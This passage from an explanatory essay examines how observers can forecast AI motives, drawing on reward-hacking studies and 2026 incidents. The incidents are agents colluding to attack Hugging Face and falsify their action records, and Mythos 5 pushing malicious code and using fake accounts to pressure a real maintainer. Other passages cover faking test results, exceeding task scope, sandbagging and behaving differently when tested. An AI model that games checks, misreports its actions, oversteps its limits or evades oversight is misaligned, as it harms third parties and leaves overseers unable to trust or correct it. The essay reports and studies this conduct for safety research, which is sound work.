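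This looks very much like the reward-seeker in the behavioural selection model, while the models Yudelson and Ivanov studied look more like kludges. They tended to stop at the first trick they tried, even when a little exploration would have turned up a better one. The behavioural selection model described both possibilities in advance, but because it allows both, neither result is strong evidence for it. For that, it would have to predict beforehand which kind of training produces reward-seekers and which produces kludges.

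Alexander Turner had taken a clearer position on reward-seeking in a memo on his blog, TurnTrout, inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He wrote that nobody had ever trained an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise reward. He argued that reward just controls how strongly training changes the network, and that calling it "reward" misleads people into expecting the network to want it. His claim about the past may have been right, but Hacker-Opus shows that such a system is possible. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* had listed a desire for high scores among the goals that training might produce, along with goals that merely correlated with reward in training, and others. It therefore included the right possibility but did not settle on it.

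Qi and colleagues trained Hacker-Opus and so knew what to look for, but they say it is very hard to tell from ordinary tests that the model is misaligned at all. A model that concealed a long-term goal would be even harder to identify, so the lack of evidence for such goals in these results is only moderately reassuring.

### How well can outsiders forecast a model?

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated how far training generalises. Those in the survey did not expect narrow training on insecure code to have such wide effects. Yudelson and Ivanov, who knew about those effects, expected their own models to generalise more than the models did. A sceptic could say that people just predict whatever the last experiment found. Turner made a similar but milder point, that it is hard to predict how a new kind of network will generalise before anyone has tried it.

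One surprising experiment seems to make the results of similar experiments easier to predict. When Mowshowitz was considering follow-ups to the study by Betley's team, the AI model Claude 3.7 gave him an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be an assistant. Evans later reported that the effect does appear before a model has trained on human preferences. Another commentator, Janus, expected stronger models of the same kind to show a stronger effect, which fits Evans's finding about GPT-4.1. These are only two successes, and nobody kept a full list of the failures.

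Mowshowitz also expected the effect to grow as models improved and then to shrink, because a sufficiently capable model would infer that the training was only about code. This prediction is harder to assess. Hacker-Opus fits it loosely, since it misbehaved where there was a score to win and not elsewhere, but its training was so different from that of the earlier models that the comparison is weak evidence.

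Outsiders can sometimes predict the result of training without predicting how the model will achieve it, just as they can predict that a strong chess program will win without predicting its moves. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single hack would work on all of them. They could be fairly sure that the models would find some hacks, but they had not thought of the one that defeated this design. Both models replaced the program that ran the tests with a fake that always reported success.

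A model's own account of itself may contain information that outsiders lack. Such an account led Betley's team to discover emergent misalignment. The team had trained models on insecure code for an earlier project, which found that models can describe behaviour they have learned. When asked how well they were aligned with human values, these models gave themselves much lower scores than before the training. The team checked, and the models were right. The result surprised the surveyed experts, though the models had in a sense already reported it.

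In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even when the second model was generally more capable. This suggests that a record of an agent's answers leaves out something the agent can use to predict itself. The first model's advantage appeared on simple tasks but largely disappeared on harder ones that required longer answers.

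A model's self-knowledge helps an observer only if the model reports it honestly. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it hacked, so anyone who read the reasoning could predict the hack. Kimi also hacked, but Yudelson and Ivanov never saw it announce this beforehand. An observer who had learned from GPT-OSS to rely on such announcements would have trusted Kimi too much.

### Incomplete histories and stronger agents

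Outside observers rarely see a full training history. When Black and colleagues tried to repeat the Anthropic study, they didn't know the details of Anthropic's training tasks or methods and had no access to Claude's parameters. They therefore couldn't tell whether their weaker results came from a difference in the models, the tasks or the training. Yudelson and Ivanov published their trained models but share their task code only on request.

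The same additional training can affect models differently because its effects depend on what each model had already learned. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, fine-tuned several of them on examples of reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS then hacked in about 25% of cases when nobody had asked it to look for hacks, while Qwen did so in less than 5%. An observer who knew only about those examples would have had no reason to expect such a gap. They would also need to know about the models' earlier training, which is a trade secret for most leading models.

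The order in which an AI tries different behaviours during training may also matter. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of an AI that tries a hack early in training, gets caught and never tries anything similar again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. Another AI that happened to try the subtle version first could end up with quite different motives after training on the same tasks. If this is common, an observer would need something close to a chronological record of the AI's training, not just a summary of which behaviour earned reward.

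Training against bad behaviour can also remove the evidence of a bad motive without removing the motive. *From personas to intentions*, a proposal for research on models' motives, warns that a model may improve on tests of alignment while its motives stay the same. Mallen and Shlegeris worry about developers who repeatedly test for bad motives and train against any they find. Each round selects for models with better motives, but also for models that are better at recognising tests. An observer would see steady improvement in the training history in either case.

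Most of these experiments also used systems much weaker than the agents observers most want to predict. The CoinRun agent could only play a video game. Open language models can do far more, but they lag behind the best closed ones, and even Hacker-Opus behaved worst in tests that people had designed and could interpret afterwards. A weak agent's motives may come mostly from training because it does little outside training that could change them.

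A more capable agent could think about its own motives and revise them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that this may be the main influence on what advanced AIs want, and that the original model left it out. The post again draws a comparison with humans, whose motives owe much to culture as well as to the conditions in which their ancestors evolved. AIs that remember their work and share notes with one another could develop something like a culture after deployment. An observer with the complete training history would then know how such an agent started out, but would also have to follow what it had learned since, and from whom.

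## What recorded incidents show

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

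The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

### Why the agents attacked

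The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about a scorer they wanted to fool. They already had the answers, because they had found a way to produce the flag for any task in less than four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they had also read the paper describing the tests, and it led them to believe that a scorer would check how they had got the flag. One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to having made the obvious guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

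OpenAI's version of the tests had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. An observer who knew that they wanted a high score, and knew how the scoring really worked, would have predicted that they would do this. To foresee the attack, the observer also had to know that the agents wrongly believed the check was there. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* points out that this was a reasonable mistake, because the published code for the tests does include the check.

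METR had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
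| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them.

Instrumental convergence explains some of this. Login details and infrastructure are useful for many purposes, and two-thirds of the agents wanted them. But the agents were strikingly careless of their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs and would only help others. Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Nor did they all want access for its own sake. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the tests, and it seems to have lost interest once other agents found no connection. (METR notes that it may simply have run out of budget.)

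Other details look more like habits from training. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, but they discussed the falsification openly in their written reasoning and didn't try to disguise it there. A scorer that read everything would have caught them. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose, so this remains a suggestion.

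Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the behavior. Training could have made the agents care about scores, and instrumental reasoning could then have led them to other people's computers as a means of raising those scores.

### How the three answers would have done

An observer who spread probability evenly over possible goals would have given almost none to an interest in how a benchmark is scored. Yet 97 of 100 agents had it, which is evidence against that approach. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, though, so their shared interest is closer to one observation than to 97.

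Assuming the worst would have been a good policy for OpenAI, since it would have meant planning for agents that could work together and find any gap in their isolation. But it would have overstated how badly the agents behaved. METR found that they often planned to get around automated checks but only rarely planned to deceive people. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join.

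Someone who reasoned from how the agents were trained would have expected cheating, and perhaps the interest in scoring, but the scale would still have surprised them. Cotra, who knew a good deal about such systems, was wrong about the number of agents, how much they communicated, their aims, their willingness to sacrifice themselves and their efforts to falsify records. OpenAI was better placed to predict some of this, because its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

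### Trying too hard

A less sinister reading of the incident is that the agents had no hidden goal and just wouldn't give up. OpenAI describes the main model as "highly-persistent", and between 30% and 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym are impossible to solve in the intended way. A commenter under Cotra's post suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communicating and hiding information useful for that. One agent's reasoning closely fits this reading. The agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but noted that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking, and decided to continue.

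If over-persistence is the cause, misbehaviour should be most common when an agent gets stuck, whereas an agent with a hidden long-term goal might also misbehave when its task is going well. The incident partly supports over-persistence, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Over-persistence explains less well why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, unless they had come to treat the group's success as part of the task.

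Over-persistence can be harmful. Many agents recognised that their actions were unethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Replaying an attack on a stranger

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models it was testing had also targeted outsiders. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tests hacking ability under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no connection to the test, into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment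 failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The testers had not expected anything this severe. Cyber Daily quotes them as saying it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions to avoid such behaviour. They had some grounds for confidence, because in April *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported no confirmed sabotage of research in simulated tests of four earlier models. In effect, the testers were relying on the model's training history. Someone who focused less on its alignment training and more on how training might reward finding flags could have predicted the opposite from the same history. AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, so over-persistence is again a plausible explanation.

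Another possibility is that Mythos 5 mistook the people it was targeting for characters in the exercise, since it called them "personas". If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would do harm.

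After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had a large effect. An observer could have predicted Mythos 5's behaviour better by checking whether anyone had forbidden the attack than by asking the model whether it was harmful.

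Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people, although Thorstad found GPT-4o's answers to moral questions somewhat reassuring. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

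Mythos 5 also made bad arguments for the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use these assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the same conclusion. Honest confusion would presumably have led to some mistakes in the other direction. The researchers think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning". That hypothesis fits well with over-persistence, because concluding that the maintainer was simulated let the model continue with its task.

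*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe and did not excuse it as a misunderstanding.

### When models recognise tests

In the same replays, a newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, made no attacks. It also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that notice this generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests.

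Test results alone can't settle this. Suppose a model attacks in 5% of tests. It might never recognise a test and attack 5% of the time everywhere. Or it might recognise 90% of tests and behave well in those, but attack in half of the rest. If it never mistakes real work for a test, the second model will attack ten times as often as the first once it is in use. Excluding runs in which the model mentions being tested may not solve the problem, because it may recognise a test without writing this down. A model could also behave better in tests without planning a treacherous turn, since it may just have learned to be careful in situations that look like tests.

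Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Thinking that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a hacking exercise and attacked them, whereas Opus 5.5 suspected an alignment test and held back. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model said nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, and they note that some models say they are in a simulation even in ordinary use.

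### Low risk because of limited ability

An observer can avoid some of these difficulties by asking what an agent is able to do instead of what it wants. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating to "low". METR reviewed that assessment in October and thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

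To cause a catastrophe deliberately, an agent has to be both able and willing, so

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(able) × P(tries, given that it is able).

If there is a 1% chance that an agent is able to cause a particular harm, the risk of that harm is at most 1%, whatever the agent wants. If the chance that it is able rises to 50%, the limit on the risk rises to 50% too. To bring that limit back down to 1%, an observer would need good reason to think there is at most a 2% chance that the agent would try if it were able. The agent's earlier weakness doesn't provide that reason, and its good behaviour during that period is weak evidence because it may have had no opportunity to do anything worse.

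An agent's ability is usually easier to test than its tendency to misbehave, because testers can ask it to do its best and see how far it gets. UK AISI says that determining whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem. But an agent might also fail tests of ability on purpose, as Bostrom warned.

METR believes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. A limit that testers measure on one agent may therefore not apply to a thousand working together. In August, Cotra predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be capable of maintaining a hidden operation inside an AI company. If that is right, agents' limited ability may not remain reassuring for long.

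### Estimating rates and reading motives

These incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often AI agents misbehave, because the reported rates differ widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million other transcripts that found only four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 120 million. All four happened in tests that were connected to the internet by mistake.

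Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to attack when it has both an opportunity and a reason. The first comes from tasks with no apparent solution. The second includes a huge number of transcripts in which the model probably had no internet access. The search could also have missed incidents, as an earlier, smaller search missed the fourth.

Incidents are also recorded only if someone notices them. AISI's security team found the July attacks after detecting unusual data transfers, and might have missed less conspicuous misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate how training and deployment produced the motives behind the worst ones.

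Those motives are hard to read from transcripts. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face incident, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they had no time to check its table of reasons in detail.

Even an accurate summary of an agent's reasoning may not explain its behaviour. From its reasoning, Mythos 5 appeared to attack because it believed the maintainer wasn't real, but replays showed that it would attack even when it had ample evidence that the maintainer was real. METR could not run similar experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred researchers, including its own, from accessing it.
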